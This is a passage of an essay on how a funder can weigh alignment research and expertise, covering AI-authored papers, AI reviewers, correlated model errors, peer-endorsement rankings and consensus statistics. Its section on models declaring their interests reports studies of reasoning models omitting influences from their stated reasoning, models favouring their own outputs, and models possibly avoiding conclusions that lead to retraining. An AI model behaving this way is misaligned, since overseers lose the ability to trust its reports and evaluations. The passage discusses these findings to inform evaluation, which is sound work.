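| Several systems, AI Scientists conference 2025 | Three AI models | 10 of 37 (27%) |
| ScientistTwo, 2026 | Two AI reviewers, separately | 91.9% and 72.1% |

The AI Scientist's successful paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of the workshop's submissions. The conditions were fair, although workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them.

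At Agents4Science, every accepted paper had an AI as its first author, but people often did part of the work. About 59 submissions (23.3%) were fully automated. *The Denario project* (2025), whose system wrote one of the accepted papers, counts only five of the 48 accepted papers as fully AI-generated. If both counts use the same definition, the conference accepted about 8% of the fully automated papers and 22% of the rest.

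ScientistTwo's figures are much higher, and its papers scored above the average for accepted papers at two leading conferences when the same AI reviewers rated both. But the officer can't tell how much evidence an acceptance provides without knowing how often these reviewers accept unsound papers. There is reason to worry about that rate, since Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that such tools have serious problems. The two reviewers also differed by almost twenty percentage points on what share of ScientistTwo's papers were good enough.

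If a good human conference accepted an AI's paper, that would be evidence that the AI had run a sensible experiment and described it properly, but reviewers would still disagree about whether the result was progress on alignment.

### What a published paper is still worth

Publication has become a weaker signal for human applicants as well. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that one major AI conference received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice the previous year's total. Its organisers tripled the committee that oversees reviewing, to 28,000 people. With reviewers this scarce, organisers may have to recruit less experienced ones, who are probably worse at telling sound work from unsound.

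*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) also warns that a flood of worthless submissions could help weak papers get accepted. Leading AI conferences accept a very stable share of submissions, and an automated system can produce a plausible paper for an estimated $15. If a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions receives 6,000 worthless papers on top of the usual 10,000, and keeps to that rate, it will accept 4,000 papers instead of 2,500. If reviewers reject all the worthless papers, 40% of the original 10,000 will get in, including many that would otherwise have been rejected.

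arXiv, the main website where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post papers before peer review, has tightened its rules several times. Posting there was never meant to certify quality, but Grove, in *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, quotes the view that in computer science a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer status. The Decoder reported that arXiv would rely more on outside peer review to filter computer-science surveys and opinion papers, which shifted work to a system already under strain. Since January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Before that, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who post unchecked AI output, such as citations of papers that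 do not exist, risk a year's suspension.

In October 2026, arXiv, which is moderated by volunteers, limited each person to two new submissions a month. CERN Courier had already described a rise in AI-generated submissions. A long list of papers is now much easier to produce, so it is weaker evidence of effort or skill, though the papers are not necessarily worse, because AI also helps competent researchers work faster. The cap may make a long list slightly stronger evidence again, since prolific authors must now choose which papers to post.

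A paper may not even show that its author understands it. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, picked ten papers that were heading for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk to him. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) that he spoke with authors about seven of the papers, and that for three of these the authors could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the text supported a claim in the abstract. None of the ten papers went forward. Shah chose them because they already looked poor, so the results don't show how common the problem is among papers in general.

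Reviewers use AI too, which threatens the independence of their verdicts. If three reviewers ask the same model for its opinion, an editor could mistake one judgement for three. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at a conference with over 24,000 papers, where some reviewers were randomly assigned either a ban on AI or a rule that allowed limited help. The rule made almost no difference to scores or decisions. This is only mildly reassuring, because in a survey afterwards 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, and 36.5% of the others admitted a use that their rule did not allow. The experiment therefore compared two policies, rather than reviewing with and without AI.

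Researchers also disagree about whether an AI can be an author. A paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry, names only "OpenAI" as its author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains that most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because the tools cannot take responsibility for a paper. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, agrees and argues that scientists who use these tools must supervise them, disclose what the tools did and answer questions about the results. The Leiden Declaration, a statement that mathematicians can sign, also reserves authorship for people.

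Some mathematicians declined to sign the declaration because they think an AI that produces a valid proof can deserve the credit. *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration as a political position and concedes that it does not follow from the concept of an author. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since one person can deserve credit for a result while another answers for its mistakes. The grant officer needs to know who deserves the credit and who answers for the mistakes. If only people can be listed as authors, a list of publications may not show how much of the work an AI did. If an AI is the only author, nobody has staked a reputation on the paper. That matters little for a proof that others can check, but it matters a good deal for an argument about what a superintelligent system would want.

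### Endorsements from copies and relatives

A developer could ask a thousand copies of a model to review an alignment paper written by the same model. By Barnett's test, their approval would count for little, because anyone who knew what a few copies had concluded could predict the rest fairly well. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the copies might differ somewhat, and a majority vote would remove some careless slips. But it would not correct a mistaken belief that all the copies had learned in training.

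Models from different developers are less alike, but many have learned from much the same text. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* points out that philosophers who argue about majorities have seldom estimated how much harm dependence does. Researchers can measure dependence between AI models by giving them the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, random wrong guesses would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies.

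Small departures from independence can remove most of the value of extra reviewers. Suppose the first of five AI reviewers approves 80% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones, the rates used earlier. When all earlier reviewers have approved a paper, the next one approves it 90% of the time if it is sound and 80% if it is not. Five approvals then multiply the odds that the paper is sound by about 3.2, compared with 32 for independent reviewers.

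Language models may also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models such as GPT-4 gave their own summaries higher scores than other summaries that people considered equally good. Models trained to recognise their own writing favoured it more strongly. Newer models may behave differently, but the finding is a reason to distrust any test in which a model grades its own work or that of a closely related model.

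Letting AI reviewers read each other's reports probably makes matters worse. In December 2026 Newsroom America briefly reported that nine AI systems had read other AIs' assessments of a paper rejected by a conference, and all nine recommended accepting it. The conference may have been wrong, and one case proves little. Still, an officer who consults several models should choose ones from different developers, keep their reviews separate and include some unsound papers to see whether the models catch them.

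### When a model declares its own interests

Journals ask human authors to declare their interests, and a false declaration is risky because bank records or former colleagues may expose it. The officer could likewise ask an AI whether it stands to gain if she accepts its research. For example, it might have learned to seek approval from whoever grades it, or to avoid conclusions that would lead its developer to retrain it. Its answer is only a cue, because the developer's training also shaped how it talks about itself. If training has taught a model to deny having any interests, it will deny them whether or not it has them, so the likelihood ratio of its denial is 1. The denial then gives the officer no evidence beyond the developer's own word, much as followers who repeat a guru's views give Goldman's novice no evidence beyond the guru's word.

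A declaration would be informative if the model were more likely to report an interest when it had one than when it didn't. Researchers can test this by giving a model a known tendency and asking about it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer risky choices without describing the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. This is evidence that models can sometimes accurately report tendencies that nobody has told them about.

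Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging evidence in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A model that leaves out hints may also leave out interests that influence its answers, though a hint is not itself an interest.

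Suppose tests showed that a model admits an interest 30% of the time when it has one and 2% of the time when it does not. An admission would multiply the odds that it has an interest by 15, while a denial would reduce them by less than a third. The officer should therefore investigate any admission and treat a denial as only weak evidence that the model has no interest. The tests would rely on interests that researchers had planted, and a model might be less likely to admit one it had acquired in ordinary training, particularly if admitting it could lead to retraining.

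## Rival schools that certify their own members

An endorsement is worth more when it comes from someone competent, so the grant officer might want to weight each researcher's opinion by that researcher's standing. But that standing also consists of other people's opinions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson faced the same circularity when he tried to define a moral person as someone who cooperates with other moral people. He got around it by giving everybody equal credit at first and then updating the scores repeatedly, so that credit from highly rated people counts for more. He borrowed the idea from PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, which treats a link as an endorsement. Some people in AI alignment think their own field informally decides who is a good researcher in roughly this way.

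### Six researchers who endorse each other

Suppose the interpretability school has three members, Ines, Jonas and Kate. Ines splits her endorsement equally between Jonas and Kate, Jonas gives all of his to Ines, and Kate splits hers equally between Ines and Jonas. Three theorists, Leo, Mira and Noor, follow the same pattern among themselves. Each of the six starts with a sixth of the total weight and, in each round, passes all of their weight to the people they endorse.

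The weights soon settle at four-ninths of the school's weight for Ines, three-ninths for Jonas and two-ninths for Kate. These shares are stable because Ines receives everything Jonas has and half of what Kate has, which comes to four-ninths again. The calculation can rank people within a school but can't compare the schools, because no weight crosses between them. Ines and Leo get equal scores only because their schools started with equal shares. If the officer had given the interpretability researchers 90% of the weight at the start, they would still have 90% at the end.

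Now suppose Kate reads one of Leo's theorems, likes it, and gives him a tenth of her endorsement, dividing the rest between Ines and Jonas as before. No theorist endorses anyone in Kate's school, so in every round the interpretability researchers lose a tenth of Kate's weight and get none of it back. Their school has lost half its weight after 30 rounds and about nine-tenths after 100, and in the long run it loses all of it. Noor, whom the theorists rate lowest, finishes above Ines, although the theorists did nothing to earn this except ignore everyone else's work.

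PageRank corrects for this by modeling someone who usually follows links but sometimes jumps to a random page. In the example, each researcher passes on 85% of their weight, and the other 15% is split equally among all six.

| Researcher | Schools endorse only themselves | Kate endorses Leo, no jump | Kate endorses Leo, with jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 22.2% | 0% | 18.9% |
| Jonas | 16.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
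| Kate | 11.1% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Leo | 22.2% | 44.4% | 24.6% |
| Mira | 16.7% | 33.3% | 18.4% |
| Noor | 11.1% | 22.2% | 12.9% |

The jump prevents the collapse, and Ines is again ahead of Mira and Noor. But her school still has only 44% of the weight, so Kate's open-mindedness still reduces its share. Avrachenkov, Litvak and Pham, in *A singular perturbation approach for choosing PageRank damping factor*, measured the same effect in two collections of French web pages, with about 319,000 and 764,000 pages. Even with the usual 15% jump, the parts with no links back to the main body held 1.95 times their fair share of the weight in the smaller collection and 3.44 times in the larger. The paper points out that this gives people an incentive to create groups of pages that link only to each other.

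Avrachenkov and colleagues recommend jumping about half the time instead. In the example, this would bring the interpretability school up to 49%, but the officer would then be handing out half the weight without regard to anybody's opinion. *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor* (2012) explains that changing how often the jumps happen can reverse the order of two pages, so the choice also affects individuals.

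The officer cannot learn which school is better by adjusting the jump. If Kate had never endorsed Leo, the corrected calculation would weight each school in proportion to its size. A school of six would get twice the weight of a school of three, whatever the quality of its work, and could gain more by admitting more members.

### Who can find an expert on a cognitive island

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that nobody can make use of moral experts, because people who lack moral expertise cannot tell good advice from bad, and people who have it do not need the advice. He calls this the credentials problem. Nguyen notes that Cholbi overlooks the possibility of judging experts through a neighbouring field. A cognitive island has no such field, so the argument seems to apply there in full. If music is an island, the argument would apply to it as well as to morality.

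Yet trained musicians often ask each other for advice. Nguyen's explanation is that Cholbi treats expertise as all or nothing, when most people who want advice already know something. In one of his examples, a teacher must decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism. Her friend nearly always reaches the conclusions she would reach, but in moments instead of a month, so she can sensibly take the friend's word. In another, a man knows that he often misjudges what is racially insensitive. He has seen that a friend has good judgement on moral questions they can both assess, so he trusts the friend on this one too. This assumes that people who are good at one part of morality tend to be good at the rest. Nguyen also argues that partial experts can recognise people more expert than themselves.

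So the credentials problem is unsolvable only for complete novices. Nguyen thinks it may matter less in morality, where hardly anybody claims to know nothing, than in a field like macroeconomics, where many voters say they are ignorant. Like those voters, the grant officer has very little knowledge to start from. An alignment researcher can use what he knows to find better researchers, at least among people who share his assumptions.

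Even partial experts face what Nguyen calls the public license problem. The parties to a dispute can settle it by asking experts only if they agree on how to identify them. Sarah McGrath, whose *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) Nguyen draws on, observes that morality has no independent check comparable to the eye exam that shows whose sight is poor. Some philosophers have proposed checking whether people's lives go better after they follow an adviser. The officer can't use this test, whatever its merits in ethics, because nobody has yet followed any school's advice about superintelligence far enough to see how it turns out.

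Nguyen considers the public license problem insurmountable on a true cognitive island. People with different sensibilities will choose different experts there, and people who agree on who the experts are may still rank them differently. Libertarians and progressives might accept the same list of economists, for example, and trust opposite halves of it. People with similar sensibilities can still have a license that works among themselves. Ines's four-ninths is a license of this sort, so her colleagues have good reason to respect it but Leo doesn't.

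### Errors that choose their own advisers

The same dependence on one's own judgement produces what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. For this to happen, a person must rely on experts to check her beliefs, use those beliefs to choose the experts, and have no independent way to discover a mistake.

The grant officer could end up in one without doing anything wrong. Say she leans slightly towards theory because proofs seem more solid to her than experiments. She talks to several researchers and finds that a theorist makes the most sense. He points out considerations she had missed, and she agrees that they matter. Guided by what she has learned, she picks another theorist as her second adviser, and he confirms most of what the first told her. These conversations have made her a better judge if her original leaning was sound and a worse one if it was mistaken, but she would feel equally well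 informed either way.

Nguyen's kind of echo chamber can form without manipulators or lazy listeners, though writers on echo chambers usually blame someone for them. In Jamieson and Cappella's study of the American conservative media, for instance, broadcasters deliberately turned their audience against other sources, and the audience often preferred comfort to accuracy. Many of the resulting beliefs were about medicine or the climate, where outsiders can check at least some claims. Nguyen's kind is also hard to escape through good intentions. Bert Baumgaertner ran computer models in which simulated people let everyone influence them instead of selecting reliable sources. This spread true beliefs only when the more confident people were also more often right. Otherwise, it spread whichever beliefs people held most firmly.

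Alignment research is partly subject to outside checks, which limits the harm done when schools certify their own members. A researcher who is wrong about how to train a model will usually find out when the training fails, but there is no comparable test yet of her view on how much we can learn about more capable models by studying today's.

### A century of psychoanalytic certification

Psychoanalysts have long had rival schools, and they gave their institutions formal power over who could join. *The unconscious sibling rivalry in psychoanalytic institutions* recounts that when Sándor Ferenczi proposed an international association, he imagined a kind of family whose president would accept criticism and have "no dogmatic authority". Freud founded the association in 1910. By his own account, he feared people would abuse the name of psychoanalysis once it became popular, and wanted a headquarters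 that could declare what was not psychoanalysis.

Protecting patients from impostors was a reasonable aim, but the headquarters belonged to one side of the disputes that followed. Alfred Adler and Carl Jung soon broke with Freud over theory. According to *Theoretical pluralism in psychoanalytic case studies*, the schools that formed around them eventually lost recognition as psychoanalytic. Freud's closest colleagues responded to these departures by forming a secret committee to safeguard his theory, and he gave its members gold rings.

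*All Psychoanalysis is Local* (Kirsner, 2012) describes how training became the main means of control. For about twenty years there were no training institutes in Europe. Freud thought future analysts should undergo analysis to learn what it was like and discover some of their own blind spots, but this could take just a few weeks, and he did not want to make it compulsory. Institutes, led by Berlin, made it compulsory in the 1920s. The analyses gradually grew longer, and only an approved "training analyst" could conduct them. At one stage training analysts reported on their trainees to the institute, so candidates were confiding in someone who influenced their careers. Kirsner says institutes continued to assess candidates this way informally even after they officially ended the practice.

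Some of the rules had little to do with competence. The New York society began requiring a personal analysis only in 1937. By then analysts were arriving from Europe, including training analysts who had never been analyzed themselves. Kirsner attributes the new rule to the Americans' fear of a European takeover, not to doubt about the qualifications of analysts already in America. That same year, the American societies announced that membership of a foreign society would no longer qualify anyone to join theirs, so members of European societies had to apply again in New York.

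Kirsner compares the appointment of training analysts to a laying on of hands. He had already complained in *The future of psychoanalytic institutes* that institutes rely on "genealogy instead of function", meaning they care more about who analysed a candidate than what the candidate can do. Kirsner is a committed critic who wants local institutes to govern themselves, but he also quotes Otto Kernberg, a former president of the international association, who wrote that institutes tend to treat research as a threat and that their training makes candidates less curious and less critical. Kernberg's career makes his criticism fairly strong evidence.

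A defender of the training analysis could say that people learn some things about analysis only by going through it. That may well be true, and Kernberg's complaint doesn't refute it. But an outsider has to rely on the candidate's own teachers to say whether he has learned these things.

Psychoanalysts still argue about what their certificates mean. Tuckett (2026), in *A Parapraxis for Our Times*, writes that they disagree about most of their theory and practice but agree that training must have rigorous standards. He and his colleagues studied about 300 workshops where experienced analysts from around the world presented their sessions. The analysts disagreed widely, even over what counts as a psychoanalytic session and how it helps the patient, and Tuckett thinks they often do not realise that they use the same terms for different things. He wants every institute to publish which way of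 working it teaches and how this relates to Freud's definition.

If institutes did this, patients and trainees would know what a certificate certified, but not which way of working helps patients most. Tuckett hopes clearer descriptions would make results easier to study, which seems right, since researchers can hardly compare two treatments that go by the same name. His proposal also takes Freud's definition as the common reference point, and analysts who have moved furthest from Freud might see that as another rival school's standard.

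### How alignment researchers train and rank each other

No organisation decides who can call themselves an alignment researcher, and anybody can post an argument online without a mentor's permission. In this respect the field is far more open than psychoanalysis ever was. But its members still depend on each other's judgement when they recruit and promote people.

Many newcomers enter AI safety research through fellowships. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), one of the best known, pairs them with established researchers, who usually help choose the applicants they will supervise. A mentor's recommendation can later help a fellow get a grant or a job. Mentors know what skills a project needs, but they are also likely to prefer applicants who already find its assumptions plausible. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from one fellowship, so their agreement about switching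 off a misbehaving AI may reflect the evidence, or only who applied and got in. Fellowships with mentors from several schools, such as MATS, reduce this risk if fellows talk to mentors other than their own.

Voting on LessWrong, a discussion site where alignment researchers have published much of their work, works somewhat like PageRank, in that people whose posts have earned more votes can cast stronger votes themselves. The rationale is that experienced readers can judge a technical argument better than passing visitors. Critics within the community reply that someone can earn a high score by posting many mediocre comments. They also worry that a visible score encourages people to follow the crowd when evidence is scarce. The site's annual review partly addresses these concerns, since members wait at least a year before voting on which posts have held up, which gives errors time to come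 to light. However, the voters are still mostly people who liked the site enough to stay.

AI laboratories rely more on tests that outsiders would understand. A candidate may have to write working code, which a bad programmer would find hard to fake, or explain an experiment she has run. Researchers who favour this approach say that experiments correct their mistakes, whereas a theorist can go on being wrong for years. The two interpretability teams took a similar view when they stopped trying to explain networks fully and turned to problems where they could measure progress.

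Theorists answer that an experiment corrects only the mistakes it can detect. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related complaint in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. *Disagreements about Alignment* explains why such disputes may not resolve themselves. An engineer who sees that a machine works does not have to examine every assumption behind it, but alignment researchers cannot yet run such a test on the systems they worry about, so they have to examine their assumptions. Success at carrying out a strategy shows little about whether the strategy is good. A laboratory can therefore hire people who are excellent by its own standard without learning whether the standard is right, and so can a theorist who hires for the ability to prove theorems.

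Funders can make these rankings more influential. If the grant officer asks well-known researchers whom to support, her money will help their favourites become well known, and another funder may later ask those favourites for advice. This would add another round to the calculation that scored Noor above Ines.

### Problems that several schools recognise

Kuhn thought that a paradigm wins because it does better than its rivals at solving a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute. This suggests that the officer could deal with closed schools by giving most weight to work that people from several schools agree has solved a problem they care about. Kate's small endorsement of Leo would then count heavily in his favour, because praising him does nothing for her own school. A school that endorsed only its own members would gain nothing by it.

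The test is hard to apply. Training AI models on human feedback made them much better at following instructions, as researchers of almost every school would accept. Those at Soares's institute would add that it did not bring anyone closer to controlling a superintelligence. The schools agree on the result but disagree about whether it solved the problem that matters. The officer could also end up favouring tidy, technical work, because people with different assumptions agree on it most easily. And once researchers know that praise from rivals brings money, they can arrange to praise each other's work.

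A narrower question would avoid some of this. *Disagreements about Alignment* asks whether the schools could agree that a given line of research, if it succeeded, would have helped to align a very capable AI, even if they disagree about which research is most promising. The officer could ask each applicant to describe, in advance, a result from the other's programme that would impress him. If the theorist can describe one and the interpretability researcher later produces it, the theorist's approval will mean a good deal. If the theorist cannot imagine one, the officer has learned that funding more interpretability research will never settle their disagreement.

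She could also check the field's judgement over time by looking at which results researchers called progress five years ago and which of those they still value. If some have lost their reputation, that would be a reason to doubt what the field is enthusiastic about now. Those that kept it would be weaker evidence of good judgement, because a school can hold on to a mistake for longer than five years.

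### Opponents who investigate together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design an investigation together, usually after agreeing on what would count for or against each side. Discussions between alignment schools have mostly been less structured. For example, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published long conversations with their critics. *Disagreements about Alignment* welcomes these conversations but objects that a newcomer who wants the best arguments on each side has to search forum comments for them.

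*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a more structured attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute brought together 11 specialists in relevant subjects who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records on other questions. They spent weeks exchanging arguments and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

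The two groups were closer on the very long run. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, to AI causing extinction or another severe harm, such as a population collapse, within the next thousand years. So part of the dispute was about how soon AI would become dangerous. Weeks of discussion barely changed anyone's mind, so ignorance of the other side's case seems to explain little of the dispute. These were not two alignment schools, though, and researchers who share more technical knowledge might agree on more.

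The participants also identified what each side should watch for. One of the most informative questions was whether, before 2030, independent evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both sides could accept the answer, but they expected even one of their best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them.

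## Measuring expertise without an answer key

The grant officer has so far relied on what researchers think of each other, but she could instead give them all the same papers to judge and look for patterns in their answers. Psychologists, doctors and anthropologists often need to know who judges well when nobody knows the right answers, and statistical methods exist for this. Some measure how consistent a judge is, some compare judges with each other, and one uses people's predictions of how everyone else will answer.

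### Judges who agree with themselves

An expert should be able to tell different cases apart and should treat similar cases alike. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, combined these two requirements in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS:

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{variation between different cases}}{\text{variation between repeats of the same case}}$$

Suppose a reviewer scores each of three papers out of ten, then scores them again a few months later. She gives one paper 9 and then 7, another 5 both times, and the last 1 and then 3. The papers' average scores are 8, 5 and 2, which have a variance of 9. Multiplying this by 2, the number of scoring rounds, gives 18 for the top of the fraction. The bottom is the average variance within each pair of scores, 1.33, so her index is 13.5. A colleague who gives the same papers 8 and 4, 5 and 5, and 3 and 5 has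 an index of 0.6. With many papers, someone who scored at random would have an index near 1.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tried the index on two tasks where they could measure accuracy directly. Twenty students added and multiplied numbers in their heads after seeing each problem for a few seconds, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from different distances. The correlation between participants' rankings on the index and their rankings on accuracy was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The golf result is impressive because the index used only how far each ball rolled and ignored where the target was. But with only twelve golfers, the true correlation could be much lower or higher.

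Ranking people by how close their answers were to the group's average worked better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. But everyone in these experiments was aiming at the same target, and the officer cannot assume that her two schools are.

Results with professionals are mixed. Weiss and colleagues describe earlier research on simulated air traffic control, in which the index rose with training and fell as the number of planes grew. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather-related scenarios. In the first of their two studies, the three groups did not differ significantly. The index alone can't show whether it missed the pilots' skill or whether flying experience does not make people better at this kind of judgement. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge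 that checking the index in a field without right answers is circular, because researchers have to assume they already know who the experts are.

A reviewer can also easily get a high index without any expertise. If he scored every paper by its number of pages, he would always give the same paper the same score, so the bottom of the fraction would be zero and his index would be infinite. A language model used as a reviewer can get an infinite index in the same way if its developer removes the randomness from its output. Weiss and colleagues call a high index necessary for good performance but not sufficient.

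A low index can also mislead if one reviewer had harder papers than another. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* explains this with a model in which a judge samples a few pieces of evidence about a case and goes with the stronger side. When she sees the case again, she draws a new sample, which may well point the other way if the evidence conflicts. The officer should therefore compare reviewers only on the same papers and leave enough time between rounds for them to forget their earlier scores, though they may remember a striking paper for years.

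### Judges who agree with each other

Other methods treat agreement between judges as a clue to their accuracy. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model for estimating the error rates of doctors who record different things about the same patient. Applied to papers, the model would give each judge two error rates: how often she rejects a sound paper and how often she accepts an unsound one. If the officer knew these rates, she could combine everyone's verdicts on a paper:

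$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{verdicts}) \propto P(\text{sound}) \times \prod_{j} P(\text{judge } j\text{'s verdict} \mid \text{sound})$$

The officer does not know the judges' error rates, so a computer starts by guessing the right answers, usually from the majority vote. It scores each judge against this guess, estimates the answers again with more weight on the judges who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This gives her estimated error rates for every judge and a probability that each paper is sound.

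Cultural consensus theory applies a similar idea to people who share a culture. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller developed it with the psychologist William Batchelder in the 1980s. An anthropologist might ask villagers which illnesses are contagious, to learn what the village believes and who knows its beliefs best. The simplest version of the theory assumes that each person knows some fraction of the answers and guesses the rest, so someone who knows 40% of the answers to yes-or-no questions would get about 70% right. The theory counts an answer as right if the group shares it, even if the group is mistaken about which illnesses are contagious.

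A small example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Priya, Quentin and Rosa each say whether a large number of papers are sound. Half the papers are sound, each reviewer is as good with sound papers as with unsound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If Priya is right with probability *p* and Quentin with probability *q*, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Rearranging gives

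$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2p - 1)(2q - 1)$$

Suppose Priya and Quentin agree on 74% of the papers, Priya and Rosa on 68%, and Quentin and Rosa on 62%. The left-hand side is then 0.48 for Priya and Quentin, 0.36 for Priya and Rosa, and 0.24 for Quentin and Rosa. Multiplying Priya's two values and dividing by the remaining one cancels out her colleagues:

$$(2p - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.36}{0.24} = 0.72$$

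So 2*p* − 1 is about 0.85, and Priya is right about 92% of the time. The same steps give 78% for Quentin and 71% for Rosa. The officer can make these estimates without knowing which papers are sound.

However, 0.72 also has a negative square root. If 2*p* − 1 is −0.85, Priya is right only 8% of the time, Quentin 22% and Rosa 29%. They would still agree with each other just as often, because people who are reliably wrong about yes-or-no questions also give the same answers. Cultural consensus theory avoids this second solution by assuming that nobody does worse than chance, and Dawid and Skene's method usually avoids it by starting from the majority vote. Both therefore assume that most judges do better than chance. That is usually reasonable, but if a whole field accepts a misleading argument, its members could do worse than chance on the questions where the argument matters.

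### When a school shares its mistakes

The assumption of independent mistakes is much less plausible for the officer's researchers. Suppose Ines and Jonas, the two interpretability researchers from the earlier example, each judge 70% of papers correctly, while the theorist Leo judges 80% correctly. Ines and Jonas learned from the same people, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and they agree on 90% of the papers. Leo's mistakes are independent of theirs, and he agrees with each of them on 62%. Someone who wrongly assumed that all three made independent mistakes would estimate from these agreement rates that Ines and Jonas were 95% accurate and Leo only 63%, ranking the best judge last.

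The error carries over to the papers. When Ines and Jonas both disagreed with Leo, the calculation would give a probability of more than 99% that they were right, but they would be right only 39% of the time.

With three judges, the officer can't notice this, because the formula fits their agreements perfectly. To check, she adds a fourth judge, Mira, a theorist who is right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of everyone else's. Ines and Jonas now agree too often for the formula to fit every pair, so the officer can see that some of the judges share mistakes. But this has two possible explanations, and both predict the same frequency for each combination of answers.

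| | Ines | Jonas | Leo | Mira |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and Jonas share mistakes | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Leo and Mira share mistakes | 95% | 95% | 63% | 59% |

The first row is true in this example, but the officer cannot tell that from the answers alone. Each school could accept the data and say that the other school is the one whose members share mistakes. Newer versions of cultural consensus theory allow for several groups, each with its own set of answers. They might help the officer identify the two schools and who best represents each, but she still would not know which school's answers were correct. The same problem arises with panels of AI reviewers, which often make the same errors.

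### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Methods based on agreement give little help to a minority that knows something most people don't. Many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and a majority vote on the question gets it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to recover the right answer by asking people two things: what they think, and what percentage of others will agree. Their "surprisingly popular" method compares the actual share of each answer with the average prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is

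$$\text{choose "yes" if} \quad \text{actual share of "yes"} > \text{average predicted share of "yes"}$$

and otherwise choose "no". People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect almost everybody to agree. People who know that it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, the actual share falls short of it, and the method correctly chooses "no".

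Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work in general. Suppose 90% of people would answer "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% answer "yes" given that it is not. People who know both percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict a "yes" share between 60% and 90%. The actual share, 60%, is below their predictions, so the method picks "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, the actual share would be 90%, above the predictions, and the method would pick "yes". With ideal respondents, the method always picks the best answer given their combined evidence.

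With real respondents, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The tests on art show how it can recover knowledge that only a minority holds. When art professionals had to say whether a work was worth more than $30,000, they knew that few works are, and most of them guessed low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but a majority vote of the panel had only a 10% chance. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to value a work above $30,000 from a half to about a quarter.

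The "surprisingly popular" method has done less well at predicting the future, where respondents may not collectively know the answer. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared it with majority voting on American sports and elections. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Events | Who predicted | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
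|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All the students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | High scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 election races | Everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 election races | People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 election races | High scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mainly users of basketball and betting forums | 65.9% | 67.3% |

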